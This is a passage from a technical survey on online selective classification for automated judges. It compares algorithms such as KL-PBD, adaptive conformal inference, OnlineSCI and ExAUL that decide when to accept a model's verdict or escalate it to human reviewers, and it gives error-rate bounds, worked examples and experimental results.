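In the three-band example, a plug-in rule could end up accepting every item permanently after a single label per band. The first label confirms the judge's verdict with probability 98% in the high band, 85% in the middle band and 65% in the low band. With instant reviews, all three first labels confirm the verdict with probability 54%. The observed accuracy is then 100% in every band, so the rule accepts every later item, at a selective risk of 10.2%, and never receives another label.

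Saketos and colleagues tested a rule learned from escalated items alone, which they call greedy, in 100 runs on each of nine combinations of a dataset and a language model. Runs that escalated less had higher regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. In one combination, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100,000 questions, where one unit is the loss from one accepted error. The best greedy runs beat every careful algorithm because their early labels happened to be representative, but an operator cannot tell during a run whether this is the case. A variant of KL-PBD with a smaller safety margin did not show this spread in regret or the correlation between regret and escalation.

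### What the bounds and experiments show

Saketos and colleagues measure KL-PBD's regret against the best policy given every level's accuracy and the same queue. With K levels, the regret grows at most in proportion to K log T / γ, where γ is the smallest nonzero distance between any level's accuracy and the accuracy at which escalating stops being worthwhile. A level close to that point is hard to classify, but each mistake about it adds little regret, so a second bound of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, holds however small γ is. They also prove lower bounds with the same growth in T, so no algorithm can do substantially better in every case. Delayed labels add little to the bounds because the queue's fixed capacity limits how many labels can be outstanding at once.

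KL-PBD can still make one kind of mistake, which is to accept an answer that the best policy would escalate. It also uses its pessimistic accuracies to compute M, so it overestimates future demand for experts and may save their time when it should use it. Most of the difficulty in the proof is in showing that these mistakes are rare enough.

The experiments used grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The penalty was 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review. The queue held eight items, and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. The table gives the average regret over 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

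| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+ (smaller margin) | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Greedy plug-in | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken as accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-UCB-4P (ignores the queue) | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On NuminaMath, trusting the model's confidence led to less regret than learning with KL-PBD. The confidence scores were informative enough that, over 100,000 questions, the benefit of learning did not make up for the extra reviews. But the trusting rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of questions. When Saketos and colleagues doubled that number, the rule's regret doubled to 465, while KL-PBD's grew more slowly, to 545. On MedMCQA, confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time, and trusting the score led to about 26 times as much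 regret as KL-PBD.

KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations. Its margin is log(O/n), where O is the number of items that have arrived at a level and n is the number of those that were reviewed. The regret theorems cover KL-PBD, which uses a larger margin, so KL-PBD+ has weaker theoretical support.

### Review queues

Queues matter because people can review only a tiny share of the items on a large platform. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Their algorithm sends a post to review if the expected harm from deciding without a human exceeds the delay it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed threshold can't adjust to the queue, so it either overloads reviewers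 at busy times or leaves them underused at quiet ones.

Lykouris and Weng also identify a learning problem that optimism doesn't solve. Many learning algorithms explore by being optimistic about uncertain actions, which here means assuming that a review would prevent as much harm as the data allow. This assumption covers only the post under review, but its label would also improve decisions about later posts of the same type. A rule that ignores this benefit may review too few of them. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for posts whose labels are needed for learning. It holds one post at a time and takes priority over the main queue.

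KL-PBD has no separate queue for learning, because its lower bounds already favour escalation when labels are scarce. Its advantage over methods that ignore the queue depends on how busy the experts are. On MedMCQA with 50,000 questions, when every review finished before the next question arrived, KL-PBD had a regret of 113, against 158 for KL-UCB-4P. When the expert finished a review in only one round out of five, KL-PBD had a regret of 66, against 10,060 for KL-UCB-4P.

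The error rate can rise even when regret is low. In a simulation with ten confidence levels, the share of questions that people or the model answered incorrectly (the marginal risk) rose from 0.6% when reviews were instant to 22.9% when the expert finished one review in five rounds. KL-PBD was close to the optimal policy in both cases. An operator who has promised a fixed α would need more reviewers, because KL-PBD handles a shortage of reviewers by accepting more errors.

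### Competing with a rule that never errs

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that accuracy is fixed. An adversary may choose each item and its label in response to everything the learner has done so far. As before, the learner sees a label only when it abstains. It starts with a finite set of N candidate rules, which could be N thresholds for a judge, and is compared with the rule that abstains least often among those that make no errors on the whole stream. The set includes a rule that always abstains, so an error-free candidate always exists.

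Their algorithm eliminates a candidate once a label shows that it would have made an error. If all the remaining candidates agree on an item, the algorithm does what they would do. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p and otherwise gives an answer that at least one of them would give. When the candidates are thresholds, it therefore uses the loosest one remaining. This is the opposite of KL-PBD, which begins by escalating, and it is safe in the long run only because of the random abstentions, which amount to audits of verdicts the learner would have accepted.

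A candidate makes about 1/p errors on average before a random abstention exposes one. The learner therefore makes at most about N/p errors in expectation, and it makes about pT more abstentions than its competitor. With N = 20 thresholds and T = 100,000 items, setting p = √(N/T), or 1.4%, makes the error limit and the number of extra abstentions both about 1,400. Gangrade and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability, but its constants are much larger. At δ = 10%, it allows about 76,000 errors on this stream, so only its growth rate is informative.

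This rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, because a learner that limits its errors to order T^μ must make excess abstentions of at least order T^(1−μ). The proof again compares two data distributions, but also counts the abstentions needed to tell them apart. For example, over 100,000 items, there are two distributions such that a learner that abstains unnecessarily 50 times on the first must make at least 367 errors on the second. A learner that never abstains unnecessarily on the first must make at least 1,000 errors on the second.

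The main weakness for an abstaining judge is the competitor, which is the best error-free rule. The high band has a 2% error rate, or about 1,200 errors in 100 days, so no useful threshold is likely to be error-free. The best error-free rule would then escalate almost everything, and matching it is no achievement. Gangrade and colleagues met this problem in their experiments on image and gas-sensor data, where none of the 600 candidates was error-free. They therefore eliminated a candidate only after its observed errors exceeded a tolerance. The results came close to what a learner with all the labels could have achieved in hindsight, but the theorems do not cover this relaxed rule.

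### Extrapolating with a logistic model

Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, allow errors but limit their rate. In their medical example, a hospital either tests a patient or predicts from the patient's features whether they are ill. The probability of illness follows a logistic model, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. If the hospital predicts the more likely outcome, it errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|s|), which is 1/2 at s = 0 and falls as the score moves away from zero in either direction.

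The model provides the link required by the two-world argument, because tests on uncertain patients reveal the weights, and the weights determine the error rate among patients whom the hospital never tests. The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the weights from half of the rounds and the distribution of patients from the other half. It then looks for the narrowest band of scores around zero that it can test and still meet the limit. To be safe, it aims for an error rate below α and widens the band by a margin for estimation error. Both corrections shrink as it collects more data.

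With probability at least 1 − δ, SCOUT keeps the running error rate at or below α after every round. Compared with a policy that knows the weights and the patient distribution, it needs about √T extra tests, multiplied by factors that depend on the number of features and the difficulty of the problem. The proof assumes that patients arrive independently from one fixed distribution that covers all feature combinations, and that the best policy tests a nonzero share of patients. In simulations, SCOUT's error rate started far below α and approached it without exceeding it, while the error rate of the policy with full knowledge often exceeded α by chance.

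But the running error rate counts tested patients as correct, so it is the marginal risk up to that round. The selective risk can be much higher. In the theorem's setting, the features and weights are scaled so that the score lies between −1 and 1. Even the clearest prediction is then wrong 27% of the time, so the selective risk is at least 27%. With α = 5%, the policy can meet the limit only by predicting for fewer than one patient in five. An operator who promises that 95% of a judge's accepted verdicts agree with people needs to control the selective risk, which SCOUT does not do.

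The logistic curve may also be wrong where no labels exist to check it. Suppose the three bands are evenly spaced in score, and an operator fits a similar curve to the middle and low bands, which have error rates of 15% and 35%. The curve predicts an error rate of 5.5% for the high band, whether the true rate is 2% or 8%. The operator would escalate a good band in the first case and underestimate the risk in the second.

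### When accuracy changes after acceptance

Suppose the high band's error rate rises to 8% on day 50, after KL-PBD has accepted the band. The band gets no new labels, and with instant reviews KL-PBD's margin is constant, so the band's bound doesn't change and KL-PBD accepts it until the end. If one error is as bad as 20 reviews, this wastes the equivalent of 360 reviews a day compared with escalating the band. KL-PBD does get labels from escalated bands, but it responds slowly to changes in them because it weights old and new labels equally. If the middle band's error rate fell from 15% to 3% on day 50, its average over all labels would take another 250 days to fall to 5%.

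The vulnerability comes from the same property that makes the regret low. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied learners that repeatedly choose an action and see only that action's reward. They proved that if a learner's regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, its regret can be no lower than order T/log T once abrupt changes are possible. Such a learner tries actions that seem inferior so rarely that it can miss a change for a long time. The problem is worse for an abstaining judge, because accepting a verdict reveals nothing about the resulting loss.

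KL-PBD+ is less exposed. Its margin grows as unreviewed items arrive, so the lower bound slowly falls until the algorithm escalates another item from an accepted level. In the three-band example, after 100 days without a change, it would escalate about one high-band item every day and a half. If the error rate then rose to 8%, reviewers would find the first error after almost three weeks on average, and the algorithm would then escalate a burst of further items. However, these occasional escalations become rarer the longer a level performs well. Saketos and colleagues also did not test the algorithm on changing data.

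Garivier and Moulines instead drop old rewards with a sliding window or discount them, and their algorithms' regret under abrupt changes is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. With a 14-day window, KL-PBD would have to replace labels as they expired. At the margin used above, the high band would need about 1,150 labels in the window at all times, so KL-PBD would have to audit about 82 items a day, or 14% of the band.

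SCOUT would detect a change in the logistic weights if the change also affected the patients it tests, although it too averages over all past labels. It would miss a change confined to patients with confident predictions, because the logistic model would then fail only for patients SCOUT doesn't test. Baharav and colleagues leave changing patient populations to future work.

Only the algorithm of Gangrade and colleagues has a guarantee that covers drift, because the guarantee holds even if an adversary changes the error rates at any time. In the example with 20 thresholds, its random abstentions would sample eight or nine high-band items a day. It would find an error after about a day and a half at an 8% error rate, and after about six days at 2%. Either way, it would then permanently eliminate every threshold loose enough to have accepted that item. The algorithm therefore reacts to the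 rise, but it would also gradually stop accepting high-band items if the error rate had stayed at an acceptable 2%.

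## Adaptive conformal inference as a threshold controller

Adaptive conformal inference can raise or lower a threshold, whereas the elimination rule of Gangrade and colleagues can only make the judge stricter. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021 for models that answer with a set of possible labels, where an error means the set omits the true label. The method makes later sets larger after an error and slightly smaller after a success. For an abstaining judge, escalation corresponds to the set of all labels, which can't be wrong but leaves the decision to a person.

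Gibbs and Candès adjusted a nominal error level and recomputed the threshold from it. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* that a run of errors can push that level so low that the prediction set becomes infinite. A later version, quantile tracking, adjusts the threshold directly, which is simpler for a judge.

### The update rule and its proof

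Let τ be the threshold and let confidence scores lie between 0 and 1. After the n-th accepted verdict, the operator sets

τₙ₊₁ = τₙ + γ(eₙ − α),

where eₙ is 1 if the verdict was an error and 0 if it was correct, and γ is a positive step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, an error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a correct verdict lowers it by 0.0005. Nineteen correct verdicts therefore undo one error.

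To prove the long-run bound, add up the updates over N accepted verdicts. The intermediate thresholds cancel and leave

τ_{N+1} − τ₁ = γ(number of errors − αN).

Dividing by γN gives

error rate − α = (τ_{N+1} − τ₁)/(γN).

The error rate can exceed α by much only if the threshold has risen a long way, and it can't, because a judge with a threshold above 1 accepts nothing and makes no errors. The error that carries the threshold past 1 adds less than γ, so the threshold never exceeds 1 + γ. If it started at 0 or higher,

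error rate ≤ α + (1 + γ)/(γN).

*Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the same constant for scores in any bounded range. The table shows the bound for 10,000 accepted verdicts with α = 5%.

| Step γ | Rise after an error | Fall after a correct verdict | Errors allowed beyond 500 | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
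| 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.00005 | 1,001 | 15.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 | 101 | 6.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 11 | 5.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 3 | 5.03% |

The three-band judge accepts 780 items a day, so it would reach 10,000 in about 13 days. A strict initial threshold also helps. When γ = 0.01, starting at 0.9 reduces the allowance from 101 extra errors to 11.

The proof uses only arithmetic and the fact that escalation prevents errors, so it needs no assumption about the stream. The judge's confidence doesn't have to be related to its accuracy, and the judge may change suddenly. The items may depend on each other, and an adversary may choose each one after seeing the threshold.

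The bound applies to the selective risk because only accepted verdicts update the threshold. In the original form, every round updates the threshold, so an escalation counts as a success and lowers it by γα. The bound then applies to the marginal risk, which is averaged over all items. For the three-band judge, a marginal risk of 5% means a selective risk of 5.9%.

### What a correct average permits

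Suppose the threshold starts at 0.9 with γ = 0.01, and the next 1,800 accepted verdicts are all correct. The threshold falls to 0. Then the judge starts giving only wrong verdicts, all at the highest confidence. It makes 106 errors before the threshold passes 1. The error rate over the whole period is 5.6%, which is within the bound, but at 1,000 items a day, every verdict would be wrong for about two and a half hours.

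If the easy period lasted for another 1,800 correct verdicts, the threshold would fall to −0.9, and the judge could make about 200 errors in a row. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this: whenever the threshold is below zero, it is raised after every accepted verdict, right or wrong.

The version that updates on every item can also meet its target when the confidence score is useless. If the target is 5% and a judge errs on 20% of items at every level of confidence, the threshold settles where the judge accepts about a quarter of them. The marginal risk is then 5%, but one in five accepted verdicts is wrong.

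Large steps make the threshold swing. With γ = 0.5, two errors in quick succession raise the threshold from 0 to 0.95, so the judge goes from accepting everything to escalating nearly everything. It then takes 38 correct verdicts to bring the threshold back to 0. Yet this step size, which makes the controller the most erratic, has the tightest bound in the table, so the long-run guarantee is a poor guide for choosing γ.

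A smaller step size γ keeps the threshold steadier but makes it respond more slowly to changes in the stream. Suppose the stream is stable and its selective risk falls linearly from 10.2% at a threshold of 0 to 2% at a threshold of 1, so that the right threshold is about 0.63. With γ = 0.01, the threshold varies around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the selective risk has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. With γ = 0.1, the standard deviations are about 0.17 for the threshold and 1.4 percentage points for the risk. If the stream then changes, γ = 0.01 needs about 1,200 accepted verdicts to close most of the gap to the new right threshold, while γ = 0.1 needs about 120.

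### Decaying steps and regret

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proposed step sizes that shrink over time, so that the threshold converges if the items all come from one distribution. Humbert and colleagues extend this result to selected items and state it in terms of the instantaneous error rate, the probability that the next accepted verdict is wrong given the history so far. Operators care about this rate at any moment, and a controller that alternates between accepting too many verdicts and too few can't keep it at a target. Under regularity conditions, the instantaneous rate approaches α.

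Shrinking the steps weakens the guarantee for arbitrary streams. If the steps never increase, the excess over α after N accepted verdicts is at most (1 + γ₁)/(Nγ_N), where γ_N is the latest step. Humbert and colleagues recommend by default that the n-th step be proportional to n^(−3/4). With a first step of 0.5, this bound is 30 percentage points after 10,000 accepted verdicts, compared with one point for a constant step of 0.01. It would fall to one point only after 8.1 billion accepted verdicts. With the same first step, steps proportional to n^(−1/2) give a bound of three points after 10,000.

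Decay also makes the controller slow to respond. By the 10,000th accepted verdict, the recommended schedule raises the threshold by less than 0.0005 after an error. If the judge got worse at that point, the controller would let through hundreds of errors before the threshold moved far. Humbert and colleagues leave convergence under distribution shift to future work.

Regret bounds are another way to rule out needless swings. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) explain in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* that steps proportional to 1/√t keep the regret, measured in quantile loss, within order √T over T rounds. For a judge, each item has a critical threshold, which is the verdict's confidence if the verdict is wrong and zero if it is right. The quantile loss is 1 − α for each unit the threshold falls below this value and α for each unit it rises above it. The best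 fixed threshold in hindsight is then the one with a marginal risk of α, and a controller that keeps swinging away from it accumulates loss.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone compared their method with a Bayesian one that uses prior knowledge of the scores. The Bayesian method has low regret but no guarantee on its error rate, while theirs guarantees both low regret and control of the error rate. In a test on indoor positioning with a 10% target, the Bayesian method's error rate ended above the target, while theirs converged to it.

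### When people audit only some accepted verdicts

The update rule requires knowing which accepted verdicts were wrong, so it can't work when humans label only escalated items. If the threshold is updated only on accepted verdicts, it never moves, because none of those verdicts have labels. If it is updated on every item, each escalation lowers it and nothing raises it, so it falls until the judge accepts everything.

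Zhao and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem with robots that learn from a human expert who gives feedback only some of the time. Their remedy is inverse probability weighting. If people audit the n-th accepted verdict with probability pₙ, the operator updates

τₙ₊₁ = τₙ + (γ/pₙ)(eₙ − α)

when an audit takes place and leaves the threshold alone otherwise. At a 5% audit rate, each update is 20 times as large. With γ = 0.01, an audited error raises the threshold by 0.19 and an audited success lowers it by 0.01. Only one accepted verdict in 20 triggers an update, so the average movement is the same as with full labels.

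For scores between 0 and 1, Hou and colleagues bound the number of extra errors by 1/γ + 1/p, where p is the lowest audit probability. In the example, the bound is 120 errors, or 1.2 percentage points over 10,000 accepted verdicts, compared with 1.01 points when people label everything.

This bound looks surprisingly easy to achieve because it covers only the expected error rate, averaged over the random choice of audits. Zhao and colleagues state theirs for the realised error rate, but it can't hold in every run because there is always a small chance that no audit takes place. In the example, the random choice of audits adds a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points to the realised error rate over 10,000 verdicts. A single run could easily end at 7%, whereas an anytime-valid method would give a stated bound on the probability of exceeding its limit.

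Reducing γ makes the threshold move less with each update, but it also loosens the bound. With γ = 0.0005, an audited error again raises the threshold by only 0.0095, but the bound allows an excess of 20 points over 10,000 verdicts. Dividing by the audit rate is the same as choosing a larger step when the rate is constant, but it is essential when the rate varies, as in the PinSieve example. If people audited only 1% of the most confident verdicts, one audited error among them would raise the threshold by 0.95.

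Zhao and colleagues tried different step sizes when forecasting Amazon's share price, with 10% of the true prices visible and a target coverage of 90%. At the largest step size, dividing the updates by the observation probability gave similar coverage to not dividing them, but much wider intervals. With smaller steps, the divided updates gave tight intervals and kept coverage at the target.

### Late labels and limited tracking

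Audits take time, and the judge keeps accepting items while people work on them. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, first analyse an operator who waits for every label and updates the threshold when it arrives. If no label takes longer than d rounds, the excess over α is at most

1/(γT) + (d + 1)/T

for T rounds and scores between 0 and 1. The second term arises because up to d + 1 errors can be on their way when the threshold first passes 1. Here T counts all items, so the bound concerns the marginal risk.

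For a judge with 1,000 items a day and labels that take up to a day, the excess could be as much as 11 percentage points after 10,000 items, ten of them from the delay, and 1.1 points after 100,000 items. Delay therefore does little harm to the average over a long, stable deployment, but it can do a lot in the first two weeks.

Wang and Simeone then limit how many pending items the operator can track at once. If the operator stops tracking an item before its label arrives, that label is lost. When only the maximum delay is known, their method decides at random whether to track each item. It follows a tracked item for as long as its label could take, and divides the resulting update by the tracking probability. With room for K pending items, the excess is at most

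1/(γT) + 6.44 × (d/T)^(K/(K+1)).

A capacity of about log(T/d) is enough to match the growth rate of unlimited tracking, but the constants differ. With T = 100,000 and d = 1,000, log(T/d) is 4.6. A capacity of five then gives a limit of 14 points, compared with 1.1 points for unlimited tracking.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the bounds. In one experiment, a system answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and its loss on each was one minus the word overlap between its best answer and a reference answer. The target loss was 0.3, and labels arrived after 30 rounds on average. A queue that tracked only the most recent items failed at capacities up to four because it dropped nearly every item before the label arrived. It approached the target only at capacities of 16 or more. The random method approached the target as its capacity grew, and with 32 slots its answer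 sets were nearly as small as those of unlimited tracking. Operators with few reviewers are therefore better off starting fewer audits and completing the ones they start.

### Why past accepted verdicts mislead

Recomputing the threshold from all past accepted verdicts, as in the one-time certificate, requires the past verdicts and the next one to be exchangeable. A changing threshold breaks this condition even if the items themselves come from one fixed distribution. Suppose the threshold is low today because recent accepted verdicts happened to be right. Those verdicts then make up the calibration set, and they look better than the next verdict is likely to be. Swapping one of them with the next item might have changed how the threshold moved and which items the judge accepted.

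The bias from ignoring selection can be large. In *CAP*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) simulated a forecaster that reports an interval only for selected items, with a target error rate of 10%. Ordinary online conformal prediction, which ignores the selection, missed the true value in 20.95% of the reported intervals. An older method, LORD-CI, missed 1.59% but produced very wide intervals. The paper's own method, CAP, missed 7.62% and had the shortest intervals of the three.

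CAP calibrates each new interval on a subset of past items. It keeps a past item if the current selection rule would also select it, and if the rule used when that item arrived would have made the same decision on the new item. Bao and colleagues claimed that this keeps the error rate among selected items at or below α when the selection rule depends only on earlier selection decisions.

Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, showed that the claim fails. Exchangeability requires the chosen set to stay the same however the calibration items and the new item are reordered. CAP compares each past item with the new one only under that past item's own rule. If two past items trade places, each falls under a rule that CAP has not used to compare it with the new item, so the set can change. Sale and Ramdas also ran a million simulations with 10 initial items, 20 later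 ones and a target error rate of 40%. Every existing strategy they tested missed the target except one that calibrated on the initial data alone.

Their own method, EXPRESS, keeps a past item only if every earlier rule would have treated it and the new item alike. This restores exchangeability but leaves few items to calibrate on. In the same simulation, 17.71% of the intervals were infinite, and in a longer simulation this share kept growing. For a judge, an infinite interval would mean escalation. Variants that compare only the last few rules, or that combine EXPRESS with the initial data, produced fewer infinite intervals. The counterexample applies to the 2024 version of CAP. Humbert and colleagues say the 2025 journal version has a finite-sample guarantee for a restricted class of selection rules.

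None of these repairs covers a judge whose threshold responds to errors, because its selection rule depends on past labels as well as past decisions. Sale and Ramdas suggest treating selection as a kind of distribution shift. Adaptive conformal inference does not assume exchangeability, so if it updates only on selected items, its long-run bound holds for those items under any selection rule. In exchange, the operator loses any guarantee for a particular moment or a short run.

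### OnlineSCI

OnlineSCI, by Humbert and colleagues, is the accepted-only rule with a step size that shrinks as accepted verdicts accumulate. A long run of escalations therefore leaves the step size unchanged. OnlineSCI's bound holds for any stream, and its convergence results allow the selection rule to depend on the current threshold, as an abstaining judge's does.

Humbert and colleagues tested OnlineSCI on a classifier that abstains when its confidence is too low. The two classes were equally common and overlapped so much that even a perfect classifier would err on 24% of items without abstaining. OnlineSCI kept the error rate among accepted answers close to the 10% target, whether the classifier learned from only 10 examples or retrained after every label, but the threshold approached the ideal one only with retraining. Adaptive conformal inference with updates on every item had a much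 higher error rate among its accepted answers. Some of that gap is unavoidable because, even with perfect probabilities, a marginal risk of 10% means accepting about 65% of items and erring on 15% of those, while a selective risk of 10% allows the classifier to accept only about 42%.

The test was easy because the items came from a fixed distribution and the runs started with a threshold of 0.8, close to the ideal of about 0.81. The runs therefore show that OnlineSCI can hold a good threshold, but not how well it recovers from a bad one.

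OnlineSCI can also freeze. Once the threshold passes 1, the judge accepts nothing, so the threshold never changes again. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method that bounds the error rate on every stream and still accepts some verdicts can freeze, though freezing was rare in their experiments. If 20% of the verdicts a judge had accepted were wrong when it froze, its selective risk stays at 20%. The bound allows this because N has stopped growing.

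Audits make freezing much more likely because they make the steps larger. With the evenly falling risk assumed earlier, a constant γ of 0.01 and full labels, the threshold would almost never reach 1. With 5% audits, its standard deviation around 0.63 grows from 0.05 to about 0.24, and the three-band judge would probably freeze within two weeks. Bandit methods also learn only from feedback on accepted answers, but they keep exploring at random, so they don't freeze this way.

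Humbert and colleagues recommend restarting a frozen controller with settings based on all the data so far. This suits an abstaining judge because people label every item during a freeze. A day's traffic gives the operator 1,000 labels at all levels of confidence, enough to run the one-time certificate again and pick a new starting threshold. But each restart allows more errors beyond the number the target rate permits. With γ = 0.01, full labels and a starting threshold of 0.9, ten restarts could add about 110 of these errors.

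## Learning from feedback on accepted answers in adversarial streams

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents the ExAUL algorithm. Like OnlineSCI, ExAUL gets labels only for accepted verdicts, but it does not freeze permanently. Lee, Jung and Park first posted the paper in June 2025, and a later version tests ExAUL on GPT-5.4.

In this setting, a language model either answers a question or says "I don't know". Users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, but when the model abstains, it gets no feedback on whether the withheld answer was right. Escalated-only labels are the reverse, because they arrive only when the judge abstains.

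This setting applies when people can correct a judge's accepted verdicts but the operator never receives labels for escalated items. For example, an automated grader might publish some marks, which students can dispute, and pass the other scripts to teachers who keep their own records. If the operator also received the teachers' marks, and students reacted reliably to every published mark, the operator would have a label for every item and could use simpler methods.

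### A bandit over thresholds

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only the loss of the arm it chose. ExAUL's arms are thresholds on a grid from 0 to 1. For each item, ExAUL draws a threshold at random, with probability proportional to the weight it keeps for that threshold. An adversary may choose each item based on everything that has happened so far, but must choose it before ExAUL draws the threshold.

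The loss of a threshold on one item is

(a + λd)/(1 + λ).

Here a is 1 for an abstention and 0 otherwise, while d is 1 for an accepted error, α for an abstention and 0 for a correct accepted verdict. The constant λ sets how much errors count relative to abstentions. Lee and colleagues use λ = √T for a stream of T items, so the operator must choose the horizon T in advance. With T = 10,000 and α = 5%, the loss is 0.990 for an accepted error, 0.059 for an abstention and 0 for a correct accepted verdict.

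ExAUL updates the threshold it drew and other thresholds that would have led to the same decision. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. An ordinary bandit algorithm would update only the threshold it drew. Suppose an item has confidence 0.8, the grid of thresholds is 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and all 11 weights are still equal.

| Threshold drawn | Decision | Feedback | Thresholds updated | Change in their weights |
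|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Accept | Verdict correct | 0 to 0.8 | None |
| 0.6 | Accept | Verdict wrong | 0 to 0.8 | −1.8% |
| 0.9 | Abstain | None | 0.9 and 1 | −0.5% |

After an acceptance, the user's reaction gives the loss of every threshold up to 0.8, because they would all have accepted the same verdict. After an abstention, ExAUL updates the thresholds above 0.8, which would also have abstained. ExAUL divides the loss by the total probability of the updated group plus a small constant, which keeps the estimate from becoming extreme when that probability is tiny. Each threshold's weight then shrinks exponentially with its estimated loss.

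Errors therefore move weight towards strict thresholds, and abstentions move it back towards loose ones. If the judge abstains for a long time, the strict thresholds lose weight until the judge starts accepting verdicts again. ExAUL could learn slightly more from an acceptance if it also updated the weights of the thresholds 0.9 and 1. Their losses are known because abstaining incurs the same loss whether or not the withheld verdict was right.

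Unlocking makes the regret bound much smaller. With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 items, the main term of the bound for Exp3-IX, the underlying bandit algorithm, is about 41,000, which is useless because losses between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 30,000. The corresponding term for ExAUL is about 1,800. It grows with √(T ln K) for T items and K thresholds, as it would if the learner saw every label, whereas the Exp3-IX term has an extra factor of √K.

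### From regret to selective risk

Low regret does not by itself limit the error rate, but Lee and colleagues designed the loss so that it does. Let N be the number of accepted verdicts and V the number of errors beyond the permitted αN. Confidence scores stay below 1, so a threshold of 1 always abstains. Before the division by 1 + λ, its total loss is T(1 + λα). ExAUL abstains T − N times and makes αN + V errors, so its total loss is

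(T − N)(1 + λα) + λ(αN + V).

Subtracting the loss of the always-abstaining threshold leaves λV − N. This difference is at most (1 + λ) times the regret, since regret compares ExAUL with the best threshold on the grid. Rearranging gives

selective risk − α ≤ 1/λ + ((1 + λ)/λ) × regret/N.

The conversion works for any algorithm with a regret bound. For ExAUL, the regret is at most

4√(T ln K) + (1 + √(T/ln K)) ln(2/δ)

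with probability at least 1 − δ. With λ = √T, the excess over α therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as long as the judge keeps accepting a steady share of items.

The constants in the bound are large. Suppose the three-band judge runs for 30 days, or 30,000 items, and accepts 60% of them. With 1,000 thresholds, α = 5% and δ = 10%, the bound allows the selective risk to exceed α by 11.9 percentage points, so it could reach 16.9%. Accepting every item would give a risk of only 10.2%. The allowed excess would fall to one point after about 4.2 million items, which would take this judge more than 11 years. Using 20 thresholds instead of 1,000 would reduce the 30-day excess only to about nine points.

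Part of this looseness reflects how ExAUL behaves early on. It starts with equal weights, so it draws thresholds almost uniformly at first. If the three bands have confidence scores of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, the selective risk starts at 7.3%. ExAUL learns slowly because its step size is tuned to the full horizon. A threshold that accepts the high and middle bands would take about eight days to fall to a twentieth of the weight of one that accepts only the high band. The theorem also covers only the end of the chosen horizon, so an operator who stops or changes the system earlier has no guarantee from it.

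The accepted-only version of adaptive conformal inference uses the same feedback as ExAUL but has a much tighter bound. With a step size of 0.01, its excess after 18,000 accepted verdicts is at most 0.6 points in every run. ExAUL's theoretical advantage is that its regret also counts abstentions, which the adaptive conformal bound ignores. But over 30,000 items, the regret bound is too loose to rule out abstaining on everything. Lee and colleagues did not use the adaptive conformal rule as a baseline, so their experiments don't show which method works better.

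ExAUL's loss also leads to stricter thresholds than the target requires. Accepting an item reduces the expected loss only if that item's own chance of error is below α + 1/λ, which is 5.6% in the 30-day example. The threshold that minimises the expected loss therefore accepts only the high band, although the judge could also accept part of the middle band and keep the average error rate of accepted verdicts within 5%.

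### Tests on questions and dialogue

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B as the answering models. The confidence score measured how well an answer agreed with five other sampled answers. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, stood in for the user and compared each answer with the reference answer. The table shows the selective risk on 30,000 Natural Questions items with a target of 20%.

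| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Exp3-IX, without unlocking | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Same loss, full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

On TriviaQA, with a 5% target, ExAUL also controlled the risk much better than Exp3-IX. However, GPT-5.4-nano agreed with human annotators on only 91.7% of a sample of Natural Questions answers, so an error rate near 5% by its labels is weak evidence of 95% agreement with people.

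In a test on longer answers, ExAUL kept its selective risk below the 30% target but withheld most of the claims. GPT-5.4-nano answered questions from the ASQA dataset and split its answers into factual claims, 47.8% of which were wrong. Each method then accepted or withheld each claim. ExAUL's selective risk was 25.4%, and it withheld 68.2% of the claims. With full feedback, the risk fell to 21.1% and the share withheld rose to 73.8%. One would expect this further drop below the target from a loss that favours strict thresholds.

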